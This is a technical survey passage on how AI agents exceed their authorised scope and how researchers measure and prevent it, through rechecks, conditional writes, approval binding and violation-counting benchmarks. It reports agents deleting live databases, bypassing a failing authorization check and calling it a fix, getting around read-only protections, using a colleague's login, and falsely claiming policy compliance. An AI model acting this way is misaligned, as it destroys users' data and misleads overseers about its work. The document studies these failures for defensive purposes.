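GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after the change in 34 runs and Sonnet did so in 12, which largely explains the difference between them. Notices worked well, but a change can still happen after an agent has finished reading.

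### Rechecking just before the action

The simplest remedy is to repeat the check immediately before acting, which can shorten the gap between check and action from minutes to milliseconds. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the benefit in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, with 16 operations such as canceling a job or granting a role. In one setting, where 16 other programs kept changing the records and 0.3 seconds passed between reading and writing, 66% of writes made without a recheck were unsafe. With a recheck, the rate did not exceed 0.2% in any setting. But the recheck prevented no unsafe writes when the researchers forced a change between the recheck and the write.

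Combining the check and the action in one tool also shortens the gap, because the model no longer generates text between them. For example, `git branch -d` refuses to delete a local branch with unmerged work. *Mind the Gap* (2025), the first study of this problem in language-model agents, used such tools along with rewritten prompts and monitoring. According to Rashidi, the share of runs with a check-to-use flaw fell by only a third, from 12% to 8%.

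### Making the action conditional

To close the gap completely, the system that carries out the action must check and act in a single step that no other change can interrupt. In the branch example, the agent would ask the server to delete `fix-login` only if its last commit is still `a1f3`. Git supports this with the `--force-with-lease` option, and many databases and web services have similar conditional writes.

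This kind of condition is a version check, which blocks the action after any change to the record, even a harmless one. If the colleague had also merged `c7d9` into the main branch, the user would still want the branch deleted, but the version check would block the deletion. A condition check instead tests the facts that matter, here whether the branch is merged now. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) applies the same idea to long-running agents by checking whether new evidence contradicts a reason for the pending action.

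Zheng and colleagues compared these methods in 3,520 scripted trials each. In most trials a harmful or harmless change landed in the gap.

| Method | Trials with an unsafe write | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Recheck, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Write only if the version is unchanged | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
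| Write only if the conditions hold | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Lock the record, check, then write | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |

The condition check looks perfect here because every harmful change broke a condition that the researchers had written down. They also tried five harmful changes that the conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that had expired. The condition check missed all five, while the version check stopped the three that altered the record. A version check is safer when nobody can list every condition that matters, as long as a false alarm only makes the agent check again.

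Conditions that involve several records are harder to enforce. One operation was supposed to delete a file only if nothing else referred to it. When another program added a reference at the same moment, the database deleted the file in all 100 trials, even though the delete command checked for references. Requiring both programs to lock the file's record first fixed the problem and added about 0.2 milliseconds.

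These techniques come from databases, and the trials in the table used scripted actions. Zheng and colleagues also replayed 3,456 actions proposed by three small language models, which exposed a problem specific to agents. The models had to give the version number of the record they had seen, and one of them, Phi-4-mini, got it wrong 43.7% of the time. Sometimes the wrong number matched the record's new version, so the check passed. Across the three models, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. When the harness tracked the version instead, there were no unsafe writes.

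The message a model gets after a blocked write also affects whether it tries again. Small models retried the forbidden write 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record, compared with 1.6% when the message gave the failed condition and its current value.

### Locking the resource

A lock keeps others from changing a record until the agent has finished with it. The lock in the table lasted under about a millisecond because the program took the lock only when it was ready to write. An agent that locks everything it reads and keeps the locks while it thinks can block others for minutes.

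In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways to coordinate agents on ten workloads in which several agents changed the same system. Without coordination, 13% of trials ended correctly. With locks, the agents were only 1.04 times as fast as when taking turns, and trials averaged 0.81 deadlocks, in which agents wait for each other's locks and none can continue. The other standard database method lets all agents work freely, then discards an agent's work if something it read has changed. This was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

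Their own system notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent then decides whether the change affects its plan and repairs only the affected steps. Compared with having agents take turns, the system was 1.4 times as fast, used 1.15 times as many tokens, and came within 5% on correctness. But it relies on the agent's judgment, and in 5% of trials a cheap model misjudged whether a change was relevant. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) still recommends locking before an agent reads if wasted model calls would be a greater loss than the reduced collaboration.

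### Staging the action or preparing to undo it

Staging keeps the agent's changes separate until someone accepts them. CAPER does this for one command at a time, while YoloFS, the file system from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, does it for a whole session. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but the original files don't change until the user commits the changes, which the agent can't do. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject it in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS.

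Staging also has a check-to-use gap. The original files may change while the agent's version waits for review, so the final commit needs a version check too. Staging doesn't work for a live system such as a cluster of servers, where an agent has to make a change to see the change's effect.

For such systems, the alternative is to prepare a way to undo each action. Database designers have long used compensating actions to do this. In CoAgent, before a tool acts, it saves what it would need to undo the action, for example by copying a database before deleting it. If an action can't be undone, the system holds it back until every agent ahead in the planned order has finished. A simple log of edits is not enough; *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that can reverse the agent's own file edits but misses files that a shell command changed along the way. Planning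 ahead matters because, among the reports of file damage that recorded whether recovery was possible, 40% described at least some permanent loss.

### Approving an effect instead of a call

A person may approve `sh ./deploy.sh` after reading the script, but the approval covers only the command's text. If a colleague edits the script before it runs, the same command does something the person never approved. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 flaws of this general kind that developers had fixed in three agent products. In five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product did. For example, a product could start a run on a different machine from the one the person had approved. Thirteen of the flaws were in one product, OpenClaw, so this sample doesn't show how common the problem is.

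The remedy is to tie the approval to the specific change it allows. The approval records the operation, its exact target, a fingerprint of the content, the facts it depends on and often an expiry time. For the branch, it might read "delete `fix-login` from the shared server while its last commit is `a1f3`". The service that carries out the action checks the request against this record in the same step as it makes the change.

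A check must test all its conditions against the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the manager approves a change to that version but later withdraws the second approval. If a system separately checks whether any approval is live and whether version 8 is current, both checks pass, although nobody currently approves a change to version 8. The live approval is for version 7.

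Santos-Grueiro tested this check with agents that fixed bugs and published the fixes. After each agent had read its approval to publish to the live system, the owner withdrew that approval. When the service checked only the state of the code, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 still published to the live system in all 12 runs. When the service also checked the approval, they did so in none of the 12 runs. In 11 of those runs, they instead published to a test system, which had its own approval and was the fallback named in their instructions.

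The check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Strict binding can also block work people want, which is a bigger drawback than the delay. In one test, all five models sent two approved changes to the same ticket at once. The first change advanced the ticket's version, so the second needed a new approval. Binding each approval only to the relevant fields would avoid some of these blocks, but someone has to decide which fields are relevant.

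If a separate service handles approvals, it can issue a short-lived, single-use pass for the exact effect. That pass stays valid until it expires, even if the owner withdraws the approval.

### Repeating an action after a timeout

An agent may also act twice on one approval. Suppose a user approves a $500 transfer and the bank carries it out, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the transfer happened, so it may try again.

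Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often this happens. They ran models from three families on 282 high-risk actions, with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three runs of each, for 10,152 trajectories. Agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of the trajectories.

| What the agent experienced | Runs in which it proposed the action again |
|---|---|
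| Lost confirmation | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Handover to another agent, or restart | 24% |

These rates cover only cases where the outcome was already unclear, so they don't show how often agents repeat actions in general. Retrying is also correct if the first attempt failed, so the system needs to allow a retry without allowing a second transfer.

A single-use token, which authorizes only one call, doesn't achieve this. In the study, the system rejected the used token but issued a new one for each repeated request. Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, instead tracks the user's authorization through three states.

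1. *Issued.* The system stores the exact action, the user's confirmation and the number of times the action may run. A repeated request with the same confirmation leads back to this record.
2. *Prepared.* Just before the action runs, the system marks the authorization as in use and creates an idempotency key, an identifier that every attempt at this action will carry. If two agents try to use the authorization at once, only one succeeds. The user can no longer withdraw it.
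3. *Committed.* The bank returns a receipt with the same key, and the system marks the authorization as spent.

If no receipt arrives, the authorization stays in the prepared state and the agent retries with the same key. If the bank has already made the transfer, it recognizes the key and returns the earlier result. A user who wants two transfers has to confirm again or authorize two from the start.

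CapLease prevented every duplicate in the tests, including 12,000 tests in which the researchers stopped and restarted the software at awkward moments. An ordinary server database that stored the same states did equally well, so the protection comes from keeping a lasting record rather than from the form of the token. Issuing, preparing and committing an authorization took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

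Idempotency keys are an established feature of web services, but if the outside service ignores them, a retry can still cause a second transfer. The system must also recognize when two differently written calls mean the same thing. With rules written for each tool, it missed 0.9% of equivalent pairs, down from 13.9%.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a series of actions can break a rule about the series as a whole, even if each action is authorized when it runs and happens only once.

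## How violations are counted

A violation count depends on how much of the record the checker reads. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes four ways a business workflow can pass every check on its steps and still break a policy. One is a cumulative sum that exceeds a limit. Suppose an agent may issue refunds of up to $100 each and $500 a day. If it issues ten refunds of $90 in one day, a checker that reads one refund at a time finds no violation, but the sixth refund takes the total past the daily limit.

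### Ten runs scored in eight ways

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and takes 50 actions in each. A gate blocks one forbidden action, and six other forbidden actions take effect. The invented penalties are 1 point for opening a private file and 100 points for deleting the only copy of a document.

| Run | Task completed | Forbidden actions attempted | Forbidden actions committed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
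| 1–5 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | Yes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | No | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per action | 7 ÷ 500 | 1.4% |
| Violations per action | 6 ÷ 500 | 1.2% |
| Runs with an attempt | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
| Runs with a violation | 3 ÷ 10 | 30% |
| Completed runs with a violation | 2 ÷ 8 | 25% |
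| Average cost per run | 105 ÷ 10 | 10.5 |
| Tasks completed | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |

Preventing the violations in run 8 reduces violations per action by two-thirds but hardly changes the cost. Preventing the single violation in run 9 removes 95% of the cost but only a sixth of the violations.

Counting attempted violations measures how the agent behaves, while counting committed violations measures the agent and its safeguards together. In tests by Kang and colleagues, a verifier approved a payment because the agent claimed that a $200 gift card covered a $192 fare difference. The booking system rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low. The database didn't change and the task earned full marks, so a count of committed violations would miss the verifier's mistake. For agents without a guard, *LEANGUARD* reports both how many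 calls broke a rule and how many of those calls ran and changed something. Counting attempts can also distort the result, because an agent that retries a blocked action five times adds five to the count.

Weighting violations by severity can reverse a ranking. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16.9%. But Gemini CLI's severity scores added up to 584 and Claude Code's to 173, and Gemini CLI had 55 critical violations to Claude Code's 14. These totals depend on chosen weights, as does the expected cumulative cost in constrained reinforcement learning. If the deletion in run 9 were weighted at 10 points instead of 100, the average cost per run would be 1.5.

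In reinforcement learning, the number of violations also depends on when counting starts. An agent that commits 800 violations during training and none afterwards has a perfect record if researchers test only the finished policy. That record is the relevant one if the agent trained in a simulator, where the violations harmed nobody. If it trained on a real robot or a live service, the 800 violations matter too. If an agent keeps learning while in use, researchers need to keep a running total of its violations.

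### How small rates compound

If each action has an independent probability p of being a violation, the chance of at least one violation in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being a violation, a 500-action task has about a 39% chance of containing at least one. To keep that chance below 1%, the violation rate per action would have to be about 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

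Violations are often not independent, since an agent that misreads its instructions may break the same rule repeatedly. At a violation rate of 0.1% per action, a 500-action task averages half a violation, however the violations are distributed. If they always came in groups of ten, only 5% of tasks would contain any. A per-action rate is therefore not enough to determine how many users an agent's violations affect.

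### What zero violations can prove

An agent with a violation rate of p completes n independent actions without a violation with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a chess agent makes 10,000 moves without an illegal one, its true rate of illegal moves could still be as high as about 0.03%. At that rate, a 500-action task would have a 14% chance of containing at least one violation. Showing that the rate is below 0.002% would take about 150,000 actions without a violation.

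If errors cluster within games, counting games is safer than counting moves. Ten thousand moves might come from 250 games of 40 moves each. If none of these games contains an illegal move, the upper bound on the share of games with an illegal move is about 1.2%, even if the moves within a game are not independent. The games themselves must be independent and similar to those the agent will play later.

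Repeated runs of the same task can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks, where overstepping caused direct harm in one task of each pair but not in the other. They ran each pair with 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness. The difference in violation rates looked highly significant (p = 0.002) when they treated all 2,184 matched runs as independent, but it was not significant (p = 0.12) when they treated each pair of tasks as one observation.

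### Safe^k and Violate@k

Two measures describe what happens when an agent performs the same task k times. Safe^k is the probability that none of the runs contains a violation, and Violate@k is the probability that at least one does. If v of n test runs contained a violation, the estimates are

Safe^k = C(n − v, k)/C(n, k),

Violate@k = 1 − Safe^k.

Safe^k uses the formula for pass^k but counts safe runs instead of successful ones. An agent that breaks a rule in 2 of 10 runs has a Safe^3 of 56/120, or 47%, and a Violate@3 of 53%.

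Zhang and colleagues use a stricter Safe^k, which also requires the agent to complete the task every time. They ran 30 tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations, giving 720 agent-task pairs. Safe^3 was 63.6% and Violate@3 was 24.3%. In the other 87 pairs, the agent never overstepped but failed to complete the task in at least one run. Without the completion requirement, Safe^3 would be 75.7%.

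These results also suggest that violations are concentrated in particular tasks. Across the full benchmark, 19.2% of runs contained a violation. If each of a task's three runs had an independent 19.2% chance of a violation, Violate@3 would be about 47%, nearly twice the observed figure. So testers would probably find more new problems by adding tasks than by rerunning existing ones.

### Reporting violations with task success

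An agent that does nothing breaks no rule, so a violation rate means little without a completion rate. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested five sets of permission rules on 225 replayed runs with injected faults and misuse. From the loosest set to the strictest, the share of violations prevented rose from zero to 68.1%, but task success fell from 35.6% to 6.7%.

Zhang and colleagues judge completion and authorization separately, which divides their 6,864 runs into four groups.

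| | Within authority | Outside authority |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 5,118 | 1,209 |
| Task not completed | 431 | 106 |

The agents committed violations in 19.1% of the runs they completed and 19.7% of those they didn't. Checking only the completed runs would have missed 106 runs with violations.

*Completion under policy* (CuP) combines the two judgments in one number. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, define it as

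CuP = (1/T) Σ_t C_t × 1[V_t = 0],

where T is the number of tasks, C_t is 1 if the agent completed task t and 0 otherwise, V_t is the number of violations, and the last factor is 1 only if there were none. Their 375 tasks take place in three business web applications, with rules such as asking the user before deleting a customer record.

In the original tests, three agents built on GPT-4o completed an average of 24.3% of the tasks, but they completed only 15.0% without a violation, the rate called CuP. About 38% of the completed tasks therefore involved a violation. CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while the completion rate hardly changed. A task counted as a success if any of three attempts succeeded, which can hide violations in the other two. When Levy and colleagues required all three attempts to succeed within policy, the agents scored between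 2% and 5%.

A small gap between completion and CuP does not always mean an agent is careful. WebVoyager, one of the three agents, completed 12.8% of tasks and had a CuP of 10.3%. Levy and colleagues say the gap is small because the agent rarely got far enough for the rules to apply.

*SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on tasks from two of the three applications. GPT-5.4-mini completed 17.5% of them, with a CuP of 14.2%. With a library of skills and warnings learned from earlier tasks, it completed 38.9%, with a CuP of 31.3%. CuP more than doubled, but the share of completed tasks with a violation stayed at about 19%. That share fell from 75% to 25% in SuiteCRM, which manages customer records, but rose from zero to 15% in GitLab, which hosts code.

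CuP can still reward inaction when the correct response to some tasks is to change nothing, as with Yu's airline agent. Developers can detect this by also measuring how often the agent takes permitted actions when a task requires them.

### Where the verdict comes from

Every violation count also depends on what decides that an action was a violation.

| Source of the verdict | What it misses | Agreement with people |
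|---|---|---|
| Errors from the environment | Forbidden actions that the environment accepts | Exact for games with complete rules |
| Comparison with the correct final state | Skipped steps and blocked attempts | Rarely measured |
| A reference set of tools | Misuse of a tool in the set | People called 93% of the extra calls unwanted for precise requests and 64% for vague ones |
| Fixed rules applied to a log | Anything not logged or not foreseen | 44 of 50 runs |
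| A language model as judge | Actions outside its instructions, and some unclear cases | 97 of 100 runs in one test, 44 of 50 actions in another |

Counting environment errors works well in chess, but many business tools run any well-formed call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that 78% of failures on τ²-Bench's airline tasks were silent and left the database in the wrong final state. Comparing the final database with the correct one would catch these failures but wouldn't separate forbidden changes from ordinary mistakes, such as booking the wrong seat.

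State comparison also misses violations that leave the right result. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) examines runs in which the agent skips a required check but still reaches the correct state. Finding these runs requires a list of necessary steps, and it can be unclear whether a listed step is necessary. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline run that earned full marks although the agent did not look up the reservation again after canceling it. The missing step came from a plan that the evaluation tool had predicted, so it is debatable whether the agent broke a rule.

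Comparing an agent's calls with a reference set of tools, as in OVERACT, makes extra calls easy to count, but every extra call counts as a violation. This method also misses cases where an agent uses the right tool on the wrong account.

Qu and colleagues count violations by applying fixed rules to a log of commands, tool calls and file changes. In a check of 50 runs, the rules flagged 25, and human annotators agreed with 19. All six false alarms came from one type of scenario, in which a rule misfired when the record of files was empty. The annotators found no violations in the 25 unflagged runs, which gives a recall of 100%, but by the zero-event bound the rules could be missing violations in up to about 11% of unflagged runs. The annotators had also seen the rules' verdicts, which may have influenced their own. The rules can't detect a change on a remote service that the log doesn't cover.

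A model can judge actions that are hard to describe in a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the full record of each run and a list of forbidden actions, and its judgments matched a person's on 97 of 100 runs. In one disagreement, an agent asked to send performance dates to a booking agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The person considered the extra details outside the request, but the model treated them as useful context. The judge checks only for the listed actions, so the benchmark's violation rate leaves out any others.

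Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used a broader definition in *Beyond Task Completion*, counting false statements to the customer and unanswered questions as well as forbidden actions. They had GPT-5 judge successful runs on τ-bench, and it found problems in 27% to 78% of them, depending on the model and the type of task. Because the definition is broader, these figures are not comparable with the 38% from ST-WebAgentBench. GPT-5 was also one of the three agents it judged.

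The agent's own account is the weakest evidence of whether it followed the rules. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests whether agents follow long workplace handbooks. One handbook required written authorization from either of two named people before anyone began to dismiss an employee. When a vice president who was not one of the two ordered an immediate dismissal, GPT-5.5 revoked the employee's access, requested their final pay and announced the departure. In nearly every failed run in the benchmark, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken.

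## How often current agents exceed their scope

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted a company's live database during a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion erased data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that he could not roll the deletion back, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive announced plans to separate development databases from live ones and to add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

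In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a rental-management company. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The hosting company accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation and kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data. Access tokens with broad permissions also let the agent, which was working on a test system, reach the live one.

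*I broke something* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another case in September, in which an agent deleted 48,000 files. Such incidents show how much damage one overstep can do, but not how often agents overstep, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. Benchmarks measure this by giving every agent the same tasks and counting the oversteps.

### Coding tasks with traps

Qu and colleagues built OverEager-Bench, a benchmark of 500 scenarios with harmless requests that an agent can complete without exceeding its scope. Each scenario also contains traps, which are out-of-scope actions that a program can detect in the records of the run, such as deleting the only copy of a password file.

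A trap is informative only if careful agents avoid it and careless ones don't. Qu and colleagues therefore checked each scenario against three scripted agents: a cautious one, a moderate one and a reckless one. If T is the set of traps that an agent triggers, a scenario qualifies when

T(cautious) ⊆ T(moderate) ⊆ T(reckless), and T(cautious) ≠ T(reckless).

In one cleanup scenario, the cautious script deletes only temporary files and triggers no traps. The moderate script also deletes an old database file, which triggers one trap, and the reckless script deletes two whole folders, which triggers two. This test filtered out very little, since Qu and colleagues rejected only five of 505 candidates, all duplicates. A scenario that passes can separate careful from careless behavior, but real agents may not differ on it. In a breakdown of 11 combinations of model and harness, no agent triggered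 any trap in four of the 24 categories, including the one about gaining administrator rights.

The roughly 7,500 runs cover 15 combinations of four harnesses and six models. Qu and colleagues turned off the harnesses' confirmation prompts, so the results apply to agents running without a permission gate. On average, 10.8% of runs contained an overeager action, with a range from 0.2% to 27.7%.

Bypassing a safety measure was one of the more common ways agents exceeded their scope. In one run, the user reported that a test was failing with an "unauthorized" error and asked the agent to make it pass. The agent rewrote the authorization check to let everyone through, then described this as a fix.

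### When the prompt states the scope

Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a short block stating what the user had consented to. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

| Model | Overeager runs, scope stated | Overeager runs, scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
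| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

This result shows that a test can miss overstepping if its prompt lists what is allowed. The agent then only has to compare each action with the list, whereas an ordinary request like "clean up old branches" comes without one. A benchmark that always stated the scope would have given GLM-4.6 a perfect score, even though the model overstepped in about one in six scenarios when the scope was not stated. Similarly, Pochampally's models applied a written policy almost perfectly but judged ambiguous requests inconsistently. A test that states the scope can still measure whether an agent obeys explicit rules.

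The size of the effect is uncertain. In the full benchmark, which also varies the wording, the files and the traps, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios that gave no information about scope and 11.8% of those that stated it. This 2.6-point difference could easily be due to chance. Qu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the other variations and treat 17 points as an upper bound for a sensitive group of scenarios. But random variation in other features adds noise without shrinking the average effect, unless the effect depends on those features. The 76 hand-picked scenarios were therefore probably unusual. Their results were also unstable. Without the scope statement, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of them in one round of testing and 6.6% in another.

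### AuthorizationBench and its contracts

Zhang and colleagues test agents in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare. Each task in their AuthorizationBench has an authorization contract,

A = (I, C, O),

where I is the user's instruction, C is a list of outcomes that count as completing the task, and O is a list of actions that the user did not authorize. A run completes the task if it achieves at least one outcome in C, and it oversteps if the agent takes at least one action in O. For example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent reports the correct fix, but it also posts the user's private code in a forum reply. It has completed the task and overstepped, because the user never authorized it to post.

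The contracts come from 44 documented cases in which a real agent exceeded its instructions. Zhang and colleagues expanded these into 286 tasks by changing the area, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The agent sees only the instruction and the materials for the task, and the researchers checked that nothing in them reveals the boundary. This avoids the weakness that Qu and colleagues identified. Zhang and colleagues also confirmed that an agent could finish each task within its authority.

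Agents exceeded their scope in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered every task once with each of 24 combinations of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses. The lowest rate for any combination was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both with the OpenAI harness and high reasoning effort.

The 19.2% figure is a share of runs on tasks that reproduce known failures, so it doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. It also isn't comparable with results in other units, such as AmPermBench's share of individual actions or OVERACT's count of unnecessary tool calls.

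Overall, agents overstepped at about the same rate at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). But at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less often (13.9% instead of 17.0%) and Claude Sonnet 5 more often (19.6% instead of 16.2%), and neither change looks like chance. Extra reasoning may help a model notice a limit, but it can also help it justify continuing, as with the models in the SelfAudit experiments that justified nearly any lookup.

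The risk of direct harm had little effect on how often agents overstepped. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the overstep would cause direct harm, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs with harm and 20.8% without, which is not a significant difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only model clearly more careful when harm was possible (17.9% against 24.4%). Under the rule in Section 2, an agent should need much more certainty before an action that could cause a large loss, but the other three models showed little sign of this. Tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all runs with an overstep, and a test that counted only harmful outcomes would have missed those runs.

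Agents exceeded their scope more often under everyday pressure than under attack. Another 87 pairs compared malicious text planted in the agent's materials with everyday pressures, such as a vague instruction, a convenient shortcut or a person without authority urging the agent on. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with malicious text and 23.5% of runs with everyday pressure, and the rate was higher under everyday pressure for all four models and all three harnesses. One likely reason is that developers train models to distrust planted instructions, whereas everyday pressure looks like part of the job. The attacks were also written in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the agent might succeed more often.

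### Does asking the user first help?

Agents in AuthorizationBench could send questions to a simulated user, who replied only when contacted, approved actions within the scope and refused those outside it. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they asked something before completing the task, and in 21.6% of the other runs. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area, Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of overstepping were 40% lower when the agent had asked (95% confidence interval 25% to 52%).

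This association doesn't prove that asking prevents oversteps, because the agents decided when to ask. An obvious limit might lead an agent both to ask about it and to respect it. The adjustment accounts for the area of each task but not for how obvious its limit is.

In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both asked a question and overstepped, the first question came after the first overstep, too late to prevent it. Moving these runs to the group that didn't ask would widen the gap in overstep rates to about 5% for the group that asked and 25% for the group that didn't. But that comparison would exaggerate the benefit of asking, because a run would count as asking only if the agent hadn't overstepped before its first question.

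An experiment could settle the matter by randomly requiring some agents to ask before they act. It would also need real users, because the simulated user never gets tired and always refuses a forbidden action, while users of Claude Code approve nearly all permission prompts.

### Why the benchmarks disagree about harnesses

Qu and colleagues conclude that the harness affects overstepping more than the model does, but Zhang and colleagues find almost no difference between harnesses on average. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent overstepped. The OverEager-Bench figures are averages over the three models that Qu and colleagues ran in all four harnesses.

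| Harness | OverEager-Bench | AuthorizationBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.9% | 18.1% |
| Codex CLI | 8.5% | – |
| Gemini CLI | 11.2% | – |
| Claude Code | 17.4% | – |
| Claude Agent SDK, with Claude Code's preset | – | 19.6% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | – | 19.7% |

Most of the disagreement is about OpenHands. With GLM-4.6, OpenHands had a rate of 4.5%, while the other three harnesses in OverEager-Bench had rates between 12.8% and 13.5%. Claude Code's high average comes from one result, the 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the published figures for that result are inconsistent. A rate of 27.7% in 500 runs would mean about 138 runs with a violation. Each violation scores at least one point for severity and each critical one scores eight, so 138 runs with 14 critical violations would total at least 236 points. Qu and colleagues report 173. The figures are much more consistent with about 160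 runs than with 500, which also makes the severity comparison in the previous section doubtful. Even so, Claude Code's rates with the other two models were well above those of OpenHands.

The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. OverEager-Bench tasks involve working with files and a shell, and each harness supplies its own tools and instructions for that work. In AuthorizationBench, only 32 of the 286 tasks are about software development. Zhang and colleagues gave all three harnesses the same business tools, such as an email service, which leaves less room for the harness to influence what the agent does.

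Default settings are another possible explanation. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rate to its asking before it continues, but they had switched off confirmation prompts in every harness they tested, so the prompts can't be the cause. OpenHands' built-in instructions might still make a model more hesitant. Zhang and colleagues also kept each harness's built-in instructions, but they used a later version of OpenHands, whose instructions may have changed.

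The third difference is access to the user. In AuthorizationBench, every agent has a user who answers questions, and agents asked one before finishing in 32% of runs with OpenHands, 35% with the OpenAI harness and 28% with Claude's. If harnesses overstep at different rates because some ask more often, similar rates of asking would produce similar rates of overstepping. In OverEager-Bench, agents worked from a written task in an isolated container, apparently without a user who could reply, so an agent that stopped to ask would have avoided the trap by not continuing. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks, slightly more than any other harness.

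Scoring errors explain little of the gap between OpenHands and the other harnesses. All the false alarms in the human check came from one category, in which OpenHands had no violations and the other harnesses had many. Without that category, Claude Code's violation rate with GLM-4.6 in a repeat of the benchmark falls only from 12.4% to about 10.5%. OpenHands also wasn't cautious about everything. In the same repeat, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 10 of 25 cleanup scenarios with OpenHands and in only 2 of 25 with Claude Code.

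The available data can't separate these explanations. Doing so would require running the same tasks on the same versions of each harness, with and without a user who replies. Although AuthorizationBench's averages are similar, the harness may still matter for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs with OpenAI's harness and 18.9% with Claude's.

### Continuing real coding sessions

Both benchmarks use constructed tasks, and a capable model may recognize a test and behave more carefully. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) instead uses 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, each cut off partway through. An auditor model then writes the user's messages and makes up the tool results, while the model under test plays the agent for up to three exchanges. A judge model scores only what the agent does after the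 cut.

The continuations were about as convincing as the original sessions. When a judge compared each with other real sessions, it picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time and the original session 43% of the time. It picked conversations that the auditor had invented from scratch only 29% of the time.

Lim and Neo steered each session into three situations and tested three models, for a total of 900 audits.

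| Situation | Behavior counted | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's login fails and a colleague's login is nearby | Using the colleague's login | 1% to 6% |
| The user only asks questions about the code | Editing files | 6% to 31% |
| A file that the agent needs to edit is read-only | Getting around the protection | 87% to 94% |

The judge also rated overreach on a scale from 1 to 10. The averages were low and close together, at 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.53 for Kimi K3. About seven audits in ten received the lowest score. Scores varied more by situation than by model, since each model's average varied by 0.47 to 0.67 points between situations, while the models never differed by more than 0.43 points in the same situation. Each model had the highest overreach rate in one of the three situations.

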